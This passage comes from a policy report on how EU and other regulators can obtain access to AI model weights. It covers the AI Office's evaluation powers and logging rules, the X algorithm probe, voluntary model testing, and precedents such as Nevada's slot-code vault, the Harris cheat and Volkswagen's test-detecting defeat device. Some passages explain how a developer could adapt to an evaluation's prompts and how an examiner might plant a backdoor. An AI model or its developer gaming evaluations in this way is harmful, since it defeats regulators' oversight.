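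Both sides in the consultation drew stronger conclusions than their evidence supported. Uuk argued that access to weights and infrastructure is needed to find risks that API testing cannot reveal, and cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3. But METR lacked access to the model's internal reasoning in that case, which a developer can show without giving anyone its weights. BSA claimed that the AI Office could do its whole job through controlled API access with audit trails, joint testing, or secure execution environments in which the developer keeps custody of the model. Ordinary API access cannot rule out a hidden ability. BSA's suggestion of a secure environment is stronger, because Casper and colleagues found that deep testing methods can work on a model without the examiner taking a copy of it.

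BSA's argument about custody is also worth taking seriously. Regulators increasingly expect developers to keep tight control of their model weights, and an order to share them conflicts with that expectation. If the EU establishes that a regulator may obtain the weights, governments with weaker security or hostile aims could demand them too.

Article 2 also affects the limits on outgoing traffic that some developers use to slow the theft of model weights. An access decision may set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, and the developer must remove any constraint that would "materially impede" the evaluation. A limit of 1 megabit per second would still leave ample room for written answers.

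Activations are much bulkier. For a model with a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes each, one reading from one layer takes about 16 kilobytes, so the same connection carries fewer than eight a second. An examiner who needs millions of readings must either analyse them on the developer's machines or ask for a faster connection, which someone could also use to copy the weights out faster.

### Switching off the logs

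Article 2(3) of the European Commission's regulation lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Logs automatically record who connected to a system, when, what they sent and how much they received.

A developer that can read such a log can adapt to the test. If the examiners send 500 prompts about one method of breaking into power stations, the developer could add a filter for those prompts before the evaluation ends. Uuk supported the rule for this reason.

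The same log is one of the main ways to detect theft. Someone who steals an examiner's password looks like the examiner until a security team notices a strange location, an odd hour or a sudden large data transfer. If all logging were turned off, the team might miss two terabytes leaving through that account. After a leak, it would also struggle to show whether the thief had used the examiner's access or got in another way.

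CCIA Europe added that the rule conflicts with Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. Switching off logs might also break rules that data protection, cybersecurity or financial regulators enforce. BSA pointed out that without logs a developer cannot check that the examiners used their access only for the stated purpose. It proposed that the Commission and the developer agree on a logging protocol.

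A protocol of that kind looks workable because catching a bulk copy of the weights mainly requires knowing how much data went where, while adapting to a test requires knowing what the examiners asked. A developer could count the bytes sent to each account every minute without recording any prompts. The Commission could hold the full log itself, for investigators to use if material leaks.

The phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves room for this arrangement, and a developer could argue that it rules out switching off a simple byte count. But the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log when it turns off the developer's.

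### Who carries out the evaluation?

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Article 4 of the regulation, it can choose them in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and build a standing list from the replies, appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly, or hire experts through a procedure under the EU's financial rules.

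Article 3 requires the Commission to consider an expert's ties to AI companies. These include shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with the developer under evaluation or with any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for it before. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

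None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission could still appoint someone who had advised a rival six months earlier if it judged that person independent. Uuk compared the draft unfavourably with the European Medicines Agency's practice of restricting experts who worked for drug companies in the previous three years. But the Future of Life Institute also wanted to let people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because few others have the skills. It asked for a 12-month ban on joining a developer after working as an evaluator, which the final text does not contain.

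CCIA Europe objected that nothing stops one expert from evaluating several competing developers, which could leak trade secrets between them. It added that if every developer received the same advice, they might all have the same security weaknesses.

A developer that distrusts an expert may send the Commission "reasoned observations", but it has no veto. The observations must concern the Act's criteria, which are expertise, independence and the ability to work diligently and objectively. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails one of these criteria. This is hard to do because the developer will seldom have the expert's contracts or know who else pays the expert. The expert may keep working while the Commission considers the complaint.

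The Commission may also dismiss an expert who stops being independent or fails to protect confidential information, though the expert may already have seen the model by then.

### What can an accused developer's lawyers read?

Information about one developer can also reach people who work for another. Once the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine and sends a developer its preliminary findings, that developer has a right to see the evidence so that it can defend itself. Some of the evidence may come from other companies, such as a complaint from a business that built its product on the developer's model, or a competitor's description of how it protects its own weights.

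Article 8 of the European Commission's regulation sets two levels of access to the case file. The accused company receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company may see all the documents on the file without redactions. They must sign terms that forbid them to share the contents with the company or use them for anything except this case and related ones. The Commission can send them the documents electronically or have them read some or all at its offices.

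In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold or redact a document even from these outsiders if the likely harm to its owner outweighs its value to the defence. Internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board and national authorities are also off limits.

The rules let the outside experts take jobs with the accused company or a competitor. If an expert does so during the investigation or within three years after it, the expert and the accused company must tell the Commission, and the expert must give an assurance that they no longer have the documents. That assurance offers limited protection, because an engineer who has studied a rival's training code can still remember the method after returning the documents.

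If the Commission decides to disclose something on the file that a company considers secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material. If the company supplied a document voluntarily, the regulation treats it as having agreed that access may be given under Article 8. That could make developers more reluctant to volunteer material before a formal demand.

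CCIA Europe warned that the file could contain source code and asked that access be given on a need-to-know basis. The regulation does allow for companies submitting source code. Weights are less likely to be in the file, because Article 8 deals with documents and an evaluation would more likely add a report of test results than the model itself. But no article expressly excludes them.

### Custody, copies and breaches

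The regulation permits "access to model weights" but does not settle whether the examiner works on the developer's machines or takes a file away. Each access decision must specify the means and conditions of access, so the Commission will have to decide this case by case.

An examiner might inspect the weights in a room at the developer's office, through a secure connection, on the Commission's computers or on an outside expert's. No article ranks these options, and the developer has no general right to propose an alternative. Under Article 14, the Commission may invite the developer to suggest other methods for live information sent through an API, but it does not have to.

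The regulation also neither forbids nor expressly allows the Commission to take a copy of the weights. Its rules on sending information cover electronic signatures, viruses and files that will not open, and they allow registered mail or hand delivery if digital transmission fails. These rules suit legal documents and contain no special arrangements for a two-terabyte model.

The third gap is that the implementing regulation doesn't require the expert or the Commission to tell the developer if someone hacks the expert's computer. It does extend to experts the general duties of cybersecurity and deletion in Article 78 of the Act, but the developer might still learn of a leak only when its model appeared elsewhere.

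A developer would have a reasonable argument against a demand for a copy of the weights, and the Commission would have to explain why it needed one. The regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and almost every known test can run without moving the weights. The developer could also cite the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to BSA, the code lets developers give evaluators API access, on-premises testing or secure hardware, and does not require them to provide weights.

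### What changed after the consultation

The consultation ran from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | A list, with no test tying it to the evaluation's purpose | The same main items, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
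| Logging | The developer may have to "disable and remove" it | The developer may have to "disable" it |
| Expert's past contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Expert's declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Developer's objection to an expert | No formal procedure | Reasoned observations |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
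| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By decision, with examples of possible grounds |

Industry won more time and a way to complain about experts, but the Commission kept the powers that industry most wanted removed. It can still ask for weights, seek the same access as employees and turn off logs. Dropping "remove" from the rule on logging may spare a developer from dismantling its monitoring tools, but it does not let the developer see any more during the evaluation. The most useful concession is the new link between access and the evaluation's objectives, although "appropriate" is looser than the "necessary and proportionate" that BSA and AI & Partners had proposed.

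The Commission also kept its power to order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. CCIA Europe argued that the Act allows such measures only against AI systems, the finished products built on models, and that an implementing regulation cannot widen the power. Uuk strongly supported the power because a failure in one model can spread quickly to every product that uses it.

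The final text met only some of the Future of Life Institute's requests. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss them. The text does not require the Commission to publish a summary of an evaluation's findings or to allow more time for more complex models. The institute also wanted examiners to have a version of the model without safeguards alongside the normal one. The text does not mention such versions, but the Commission could still request one, because a developer must give access to all the elements needed for the evaluation.

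Where there is no duty to publish, outsiders may not learn that an evaluation has taken place. The Commission could have made an access decision that neither it nor the developer has disclosed.

### Inspections under the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, the EU also amended the AI Act itself through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation left Articles 91, 92 and 101 unchanged, so the Commission's power to evaluate models stayed the same. But the regulation gave the AI Office separate powers over certain AI systems, including most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its owner's own model.

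For these systems, the new Article 75a allows remote and on-site inspections. AI Office officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, question staff and seal rooms or records. They may also take copies of "books, data and other records". If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if appropriate. National law may require a judge's approval first. For each day that a company refuses an inspection, the Office can add a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Uuk had complained that neither the Act nor the draft set out when the Commission could impose daily penalties on model developers.

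As worded, the new article's term "data" could include the weights of the model inside a chatbot. The inspection would have to concern the chatbot's compliance with the Act, and officials could not use this power to enter a data centre outside the EU. Even so, the new article makes the omission in Article 92 more noticeable, because it gives the AI Office an express right to take copies when inspecting a finished product, which the office lacks when evaluating a model.

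## Which other authorities can look inside a model, and on what terms?

Several authorities besides the AI Office have legal powers to access AI systems. National regulators in the EU can obtain the source code of some AI products. The European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can examine the algorithms of online platforms, and criminal investigators can demand software as evidence. Lawmakers mostly wrote these powers for products and platforms, but some are broad enough to cover model weights. The government institutes in the UK and the US that regularly test frontier models have no power to demand anything.

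### Source code under Article 74

The AI Act leaves oversight of most finished AI products to national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a European Parliament research service briefing. They have the deepest access to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers.

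Article 74 of the Act grants this access in stages. The authority can see the system's documentation and the data that the company used to train and test it, including through an API or another remote connection "subject to security safeguards". Source code comes later. The text of the article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a reasoned request and sets two conditions:

- the authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
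- it has exhausted testing and checks based on the company's data and documents, or those checks have proved insufficient.

Suppose a hiring tool seems to reject older applicants. The authority would first send it invented CVs that differ only in age and look for bias in the training data. It could ask for the code only if those checks were inconclusive. Article 92 is less strict about general-purpose models, because the Commission can ask for code without trying outside testing first.

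Article 74 doesn't mention weights, but Annex VII of the Act in effect gives a "notified body" a way to access them. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that certifies certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. If every other reasonable means of checking a system has failed, the notified body can obtain access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters. This applies mainly to biometric systems and to products such as medical devices that already need certification. In those cases, the notified body has a clearer written claim to the weights than the national regulator.

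Authorities can also use some of their inspection powers remotely, according to Springlex's text of *Article 74 Market surveillance and control of AI systems*. These remote powers include carrying out unannounced inspections and obtaining a product sample to reverse-engineer it.

Many high-risk products run on a general-purpose model from another company, and a national authority investigating such a product may be unable to finish without information about the model. Article 75 lets the authority request that information from the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the text at Mishcon de Reya. The authority must keep the information confidential under Article 78, but a developer's secrets could still pass from the AI Office to a regulator in any of the 27 member states. Those regulators are not equally ready to receive them. Every state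 had to name its authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March 2026.

The source-code power has had little practical effect so far because authorities cannot yet enforce the main requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The algorithms of online platforms

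Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets it require these platforms to provide data and explain how their algorithms work and were tested. Under Article 72, it can order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms, and can appoint outside experts to help. During inspections under Article 69, officials may enter a platform's premises, copy its records, and require access to its computer systems and algorithms.

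The Act doesn't mention weights, but the algorithm that decides which posts a user sees is usually a trained model, so a demand for access to the algorithm could include the weights.

Article 40 requires the Commission to take account of trade secrets and the security of the service. Academic researchers can also apply for data, but a platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a researcher's request if it would create significant security weaknesses. Platforms have no equivalent right when the Commission requests data.

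The Commission used some of these powers on the social media platform X in January 2025. It asked for internal documents about the recommendation system and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year, and requested access to some of X's commercial APIs to study moderation and how accounts go viral. The Commission did not announce any demand for source code or weights. It fined X €120 million that December for misleading account badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for the algorithm.

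Section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require a service to arrange remote viewing. Officials can watch the service's systems and algorithms operate in real time, or see the results of a test that Ofcom has specified, without receiving a copy of the system. For example, Ofcom might have a platform set up an account for an imaginary 13-year-old and watch what the recommendation system shows it.

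Ofcom can also send people to a company's business premises, normally after at least seven days' notice, and can apply to a magistrate for a warrant if it needs to search. A company that fails to meet its duties risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act covers search engines and services where users share content, so it applies to an AI chatbot only if the chatbot has features of that kind, such as web search.

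### France's demand for X's algorithm

The best-documented refusal of compelled access comes from a criminal case. In January 2025, a member of the French parliament and a senior official at a public institution separately told Paris prosecutors that X's algorithm was aiding foreign interference. On 9 July, the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) gave the case to the gendarmerie, a national police force. The suspected offences are altering the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group. The algorithm itself is the natural evidence for the first offence.

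The prosecutors sent X a formal request on 19 July. X said the prosecutors wanted its recommendation algorithm and real-time data, according to *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel to give investigators confidential access. In 2023, while still called Twitter, the company had published much of the algorithm's code but withheld the model weights and training data.

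X refused two days later and claimed a legal right to do so. It accused the prosecutors of distorting French law for political ends and of threatening free speech. It also objected to the organised-crime classification, which could allow police to tap its employees' devices.

X also objected to who would receive the data, and this objection matters more for the security of models. X said the data would go to two researchers, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, whom it accused of "open hostility". Panahi replied that he had no part in the investigation and had been named by mistake. NDTV's *Musk's X Calls French Foreign Interference Probe "Politically Motivated", Refuses To Cooperate* also reports the complaint about the choice of experts. Justified or not, the complaint could not have been resolved by a secure channel, which protects data only until it reaches its recipients.

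The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) later widened the case to include suspected offences involving Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI that had produced Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes on X. Investigators then searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Prosecutors invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April.

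Shortly before that date, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the US Justice Department had refused to help. The department argued in a letter that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square" in a way contrary to the US Constitution's protection of free speech. The Paris prosecutors told Reuters they had no knowledge of the letter (CP24, 2026).

Musk did not appear. On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X and xAI, under formal investigation, the nearest French equivalent to charging them. If any of them ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation. According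 to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), in late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a forthcoming book.

French prosecutors have used a power to demand the algorithm, apparently without success, as they have not announced that they obtained it. There is no known leak. Such powers also have a practical limit. French police can search an office in Paris, but if the model runs on servers in the United States, they need either the company's cooperation or American help.

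### Testing by invitation

Two government bodies test frontier models with the developers' agreement. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes CAISI as the federal government's voluntary testing ground.

Both have had access that ordinary customers do not get. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given them early versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, versions of its models without some of those protections, and internal documents. OpenAI gave the UK institute models that had not learned to refuse, and let it read the reasoning of the monitor that screens for biological misuse. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session.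 OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Neither company described handing over weights, and none of this work required it. Anyone, including the institutes, can download the weights of open models, and CAISI evaluated several from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. For closed models, public accounts suggest testers use the developer's systems.

Voluntary testing has therefore gone deeper into frontier models than any publicly known use of the powers described above. A developer has reasons to give generous access to a tester that will report flaws privately and can't fine it. But because the testing is voluntary, the developer can also withhold a version, shorten the testing period or stop taking part, and the institute has no legal remedy.

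Some members of Congress want to make government testing compulsory. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Evaluators based there would not need to take a copy of the model. The act is a proposal, and Beyer was still asking for comments on the future text. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would instead make developers submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. The bill's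 text lists weights among the materials the department could request.

### Does the official travel, or the material?

| Authority | What it can reach | Where the examination happens | Protection for the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities, AI Act | Documents, training data and, as a last resort, source code | On site, remotely or at the authority; Article 74 does not fix the place for source code | Confidentiality under Article 78; "security safeguards" for remote access to data |
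| Notified bodies, AI Act | The trained model and its parameters, as a last resort | Not fixed | Confidentiality; trade secret law |
| Commission, Digital Services Act | Databases, algorithms and records | At the platform's premises, remotely, or in Brussels with documents and copies | Professional secrecy; regard for trade secrets and the service's security |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Systems and algorithms in operation; records | By remote viewing or at the company's premises | Legal limits on disclosing business information |
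| French prosecutors, in the X case | The recommendation algorithm | With the investigators, through a secure channel | Confidential access for investigators |
| UK and US testing institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Mostly on the developer's systems | Terms agreed with the developer |

The last two columns matter more to the security of weights than the second. Once material goes to an official, the developer's own systems no longer protect it, and a confidentiality duty does little to stop a hacker.

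Most of these laws let officials either inspect the system on site or have the material sent to them. A Commission inspector visiting a platform's office may take copies away, and a national authority that needs source code could read it on the company's screen or ask for the files. Ofcom's remote viewing power comes closest to specifying in law which form access takes, because the company must provide a view of the system in operation.

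## What happened when regulators inspected software in other industries?

Nevada's gambling regulator long kept a copy of every slot-machine program it approved, and in the 1990s one of its technicians used his job to rig machines. His case is the clearest precedent for an insider threat at a regulator that inspects software. Carmakers and medical device companies usually give regulators documents and test results instead of code. This keeps the code private, but it helped Volkswagen hide its emissions cheating for years. When a US financial regulator proposed easy access to traders' code, the industry resisted and the agency eventually dropped the plan.

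### Nevada's code vault

In Nevada, the Gaming Control Board investigates the gambling industry and inspects its equipment, and the Gaming Commission makes the rules. Until February 2026, a manufacturer that wanted approval for a slot machine had to give the Board a copy of all its software, including the source code of any program made only for gambling machines. By the mid-2010s the Board had more than 30,000 programs in a locked room next to its laboratory. An AI regulator with the same policy would hold the weights of every model it had approved.

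Private laboratories now do most of the inspection of gambling software in Nevada. The state's gaming regulator planned to have them do all testing before approval, starting on 1 July 2012, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada gaming regulator to outsource testing* (2012). Manufacturers hire and pay the laboratories, as CasinoVendors' *Gaming labs ready as Net poker nears* explains.

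One of these laboratories is Gaming Laboratories International (GLI). GLI's *Submit New Software* requires the complete source code and the finished program files. It also requires the memory locations of the winning combinations, the random number generator's starting value and the accounting totals, with instructions for changing them. A tester can use these to force a jackpot and check that the machine pays the right amount, but the same information would be useful to a cheat.

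GLI (2016) describes three parts to its examination of a random number generator: a review of the source code, a statistical analysis of the numbers, and a check of the software itself. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), the laboratory must attest that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the software it tested. For each relevant file, it also records a SHA1 signature, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. An inspector in a casino can recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two without seeing any source code.

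In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA1 fingerprint, so a dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare an honest program and a rigged one with matching fingerprints. A newer fingerprinting method would fix the problem, and the regulation lets the Board's chair approve another method.

Full access to source code did not reveal every fault. In 2002 the manufacturer IGT released a version of its Game King video poker machine with a bug that neither laboratory tests nor source code review had found. The bug spread to 99 programs in thousands of machines. In 2009 two gamblers, John Kane and Andre Nestor, worked out a sequence of button presses that let them win a hand at a low stake and then collect the prize at a higher one. Each took more than $480,000. The trick worked only if the casino had switched on Double Up, an optional feature that few casinos enabled.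 The Board's engineers reproduced the fault within days of getting surveillance video of Kane playing.

The Commission's rules for the laboratories concentrate on people. A laboratory must check the backgrounds of staff who inspect machines or supervise inspections, and it normally cannot subcontract the testing. Someone who joins from a manufacturer must wait a year before inspecting anything they worked on there. The laboratory must keep submissions confidential and control access to them, but the regulation sets no technical standard for doing so. Its protocols do not expressly require a laboratory to warn a manufacturer if someone steals the code, but they do require it to keep all its submission and testing documents, even after it stops working in Nevada, unless it gives them to the Board.

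In December 2025 the Nevada Gaming Control Board proposed removing the requirement to send it source code (*Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14*, 2025). The Nevada Gaming Commission (2026) adopted amendments to the same sections on 26 February. The Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) no longer list source code among the standard items, although the Board can still ask for any additional programming it needs. The instructions do not cover what will happen to the programs already in the vault.

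The change means one fewer copy of new code, but security does not seem to have been the motive. Mike Dreitzer, chairman of the Nevada Gaming Control Board, told The Nevada Independent that the agency had not been "moving at the speed of business" on laboratory matters. Manufacturers still upload other confidential material, such as hardware schematics and the mathematics behind each game's payouts. In February 2026 the Board told them to put this material in a password-protected zip file and email the password separately. That is sensible for ordinary business documents, but far less protection than RAND recommends for frontier weights.

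### Ronald Harris

Ronald Harris worked for years as a technician in the Board's electronics division, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. His job was to help catch cheats, but he used it to cheat in two ways.

Harris's first scheme used the Board's own inspection equipment. Agents carried laptops to casinos to check that the slot machines were working properly. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* describes how Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed code on the machine, possibly without the agent's knowledge. The code would produce a jackpot after someone bet a particular sequence of coins, which Harris's accomplices could then play to collect the money.

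Ordinary play would be very unlikely to expose a trigger like this. If the sequence is ten bets long and each bet can be from one to five coins, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences. Only one of them works, and someone who knows it can enter it in ten bets.

By late 1994 Harris had a second method that did not require tampering with the machine. He wrote a program that predicted the results of some electronic games, including keno, in which players bet on which numbers the machine will draw. Such predictions are possible because many machines do not produce truly random numbers. They calculate each number from the previous one using a fixed rule. A toy version of the rule might be:

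next number = remainder when (5 × current number + 3) is divided by 16

If the current number is 6, the next three must be 1, 8 and 11. Someone who knows the rule and has seen the 6 can predict them, but they look random to other players. Real generators use much larger numbers, and a good one is designed to stop players from working out its current state.

In December 1994 Harris and a partner, Reid McNeal, used the program to win $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in under five minutes. They then tried it in Atlantic City, New Jersey, and hit a $100,000 jackpot. Police arrested McNeal before the casino paid him, and arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. The State of New Jersey's *Reid E. McNeal* records the allegation that the two men used proprietary software information.

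Nevada authorities arrested Harris again in December 1995, this time for rigging slot machines, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology*. A judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison. Prosecutors used the tax forms of Harris and his three companions to show that the slot scheme had paid out at least $42,000, but the real total is unknown.

Evidence from the investigation later leaked. After Harris began cooperating, the Nevada attorney general's office secretly recorded interviews in which he explained how he had cheated. The office gave two tapes to New Jersey's gaming authorities in October 1996, and the Board had copies by December. In March 1997, ABC News broadcast parts of the tapes to show how easily someone could rig a slot machine. The Las Vegas Sun does not identify who leaked them, but at least three agencies had copies by then.

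Controls on copying would not have been enough to stop Harris, because his first method depended on changing the machines and his second on understanding how they worked. The same two risks exist when an examiner inspects an AI model. The EU's rules can allow the Commission's examiners to modify a running system, so a dishonest examiner might try to leave a backdoor in it. A developer can guard against this by letting examiners change only a separate copy on the developer's own machines and deleting that copy afterwards, but the examiners will still remember what they learned about the model.

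### Volkswagen and the missing entry

Before a company can sell a new car model in the United States, it needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The main test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. The manufacturer must also list the car's auxiliary emission control devices. These are parts of the design, including software, that sense conditions such as temperature or speed and adjust the emission controls in response. Some are legal, such as one that protects the engine from damage. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason is an illegal "defeat device".

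The EPA therefore received test results and a list with explanations, and it relied on the manufacturer to make the list complete. Volkswagen omitted its defeat device from the list. The device was software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test. It went undetected for several model years in nearly half a million American diesel cars.

Researchers found the problem without seeing any code. In 2014 a team from West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), published measurements from portable instruments in cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. California's regulator repeated the tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but emissions remained high. The regulators then refused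 to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

Outsiders only later showed how the software worked. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), the German engineer Felix Domke explained that he had bought a similar engine control unit on eBay for about €150 and extracted the code. He found that the car injected an acceptable amount of AdBlue, the fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, as long as it followed the European test cycle, but that the dose dropped immediately when the car left the cycle.

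Domke then joined Contag, Li and colleagues in a wider study of the code, *How They Did It* (2017). The software they analysed stored curves showing how far a car should have travelled at each moment of a known test, and kept comparing the actual distance with them. The European test covered about 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes, so a car that had gone 20 kilometres in that time could not be taking it. The team built a tool to search for such checks automatically and ran it on about 900 versions of engine software. *How They Did It* reports a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. The team also found a different device in software from Fiat Chrysler.

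The EPA might have caught Volkswagen if it had asked for the source code, but that is far from certain. Bosch made the control units for both carmakers, and the carmakers activated the code by entering particular parameters, according to UC San Diego. An examiner with Bosch's source code but not Volkswagen's parameters would have seen a function that might never run. Documents for the control unit also described the test detection as an "acoustic" function, as if it concerned engine noise. Someone who examines an AI model with its source code but not its weights has a similar problem.

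The on-road tests worked because they differed from the test the software was designed to recognize. Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, concluded that laboratory testing on rollers was "just not enough anymore". ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) later set out a seven-step method for looking for suspicious software by testing only the vehicle.

A 2016 EU regulation required carmakers to provide a confidential file explaining each of these emission strategies, and allowed the approval authority to leave the file with the manufacturer after reviewing it. This is a useful precedent for giving a regulator the right to inspect something without giving it custody.

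No regulator leaked Volkswagen's code, because none had received it for approval. The code was poorly hidden anyway, since every car contained a compiled copy that Domke could examine without any legal power. Customers of a closed AI model never receive its weights, so outsiders cannot check the developer's account of them in the same way.

### Toyota's throttle, examined twice

Two close examinations of Toyota's engine software reached different conclusions. After complaints that Toyota's cars had accelerated without warning, the US road safety agency asked NASA in 2010 to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers tested hardware and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. They reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the high-speed incidents, but warned that they had not proved such a fault impossible. Toyota had shared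 the code in confidence, and the agency published the report with parts blacked out.

Lawyers suing Toyota then hired their own experts, led by the software engineer Michael Barr. The experts worked for about 18 months in a guarded room in Maryland. The computers there had no internet connection, and the experts could not take paper in or out. They found flaws that could stop one of the software's tasks while leaving the throttle open.

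Barr presented the findings in a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over a crash that had killed one woman and injured another. The jury awarded $3 million in damages, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Toyota continued to deny that the software had failed in that crash, and nobody found direct proof that it had, so the verdict does not show that NASA was wrong about the cause of the wider complaints. But Barr's review did find weaknesses that NASA's had missed.

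One reason was a lack of time, since NASA's whole investigation lasted about ten months and covered much more than software. Barr also testified that Toyota had told NASA the car's main memory could detect and correct errors, when in the 2005 Camry it could not. NASA was therefore misinformed about the hardware even though it had access to the code. An AI examiner who relies on the developer to describe its systems could be misled in the same way.

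The Maryland room is the best precedent here for examining valuable software without giving anyone a copy. It allowed a long, hostile review, and no source code is publicly known to have leaked from it. Barr's testimony and slides did make some of the faults public, as evidence at an open trial often does.

Toyota's other documents were less secure, and some leaked through the litigation. Betsy Benjaminson, a freelance translator who had worked on internal papers for the company's lawyers, passed them to journalists and a US senator because she believed Toyota was hiding a danger. The leak came from Toyota's own side and did not involve the locked room.

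### Infusion pumps and the FDA

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, some involving deaths. Some of the problems came from software. In one fault, the pump registered a single key press more than once, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour might set a rate of 100.

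The FDA does not normally ask for source code when it reviews a device. In 2010, however, it offered to let pump manufacturers submit their code before applying for approval. Its engineers would run static analysis, which uses a program to search the code for errors without running it. The FDA's software laboratory had already used such tools to investigate faulty devices. The agency also worked with the University of Pennsylvania on a generic pump design that researchers could study without needing any company's secrets.

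Static analysis is good at finding coding errors, such as code that overwrites the wrong part of memory. It is less useful when the code correctly implements a flawed design. It would also find little in a model's weights, which contain no written instructions to check.

Under the FDA's 2023 guidance, medical device manufacturers submit descriptions of their software, an analysis of its risks, test results and a list of known faults that remain. They submit more detailed design documents for devices whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone. A separate law requires the makers of devices that can connect to the internet to supply a software bill of materials, which lists the components in their software. Neither the guidance nor the law routinely requires them to submit source code.

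No leak of pump code from the FDA is publicly known, but an FDA chemist, Cheng Yi Liang, made more than $3 million by trading shares using confidential information about drug approvals. A court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2012. Like Harris, Liang had a legal duty of confidentiality and a career to lose. Those deterrents usually work, but a regulator that holds something valuable cannot rely on them alone.

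### Trading code without a subpoena

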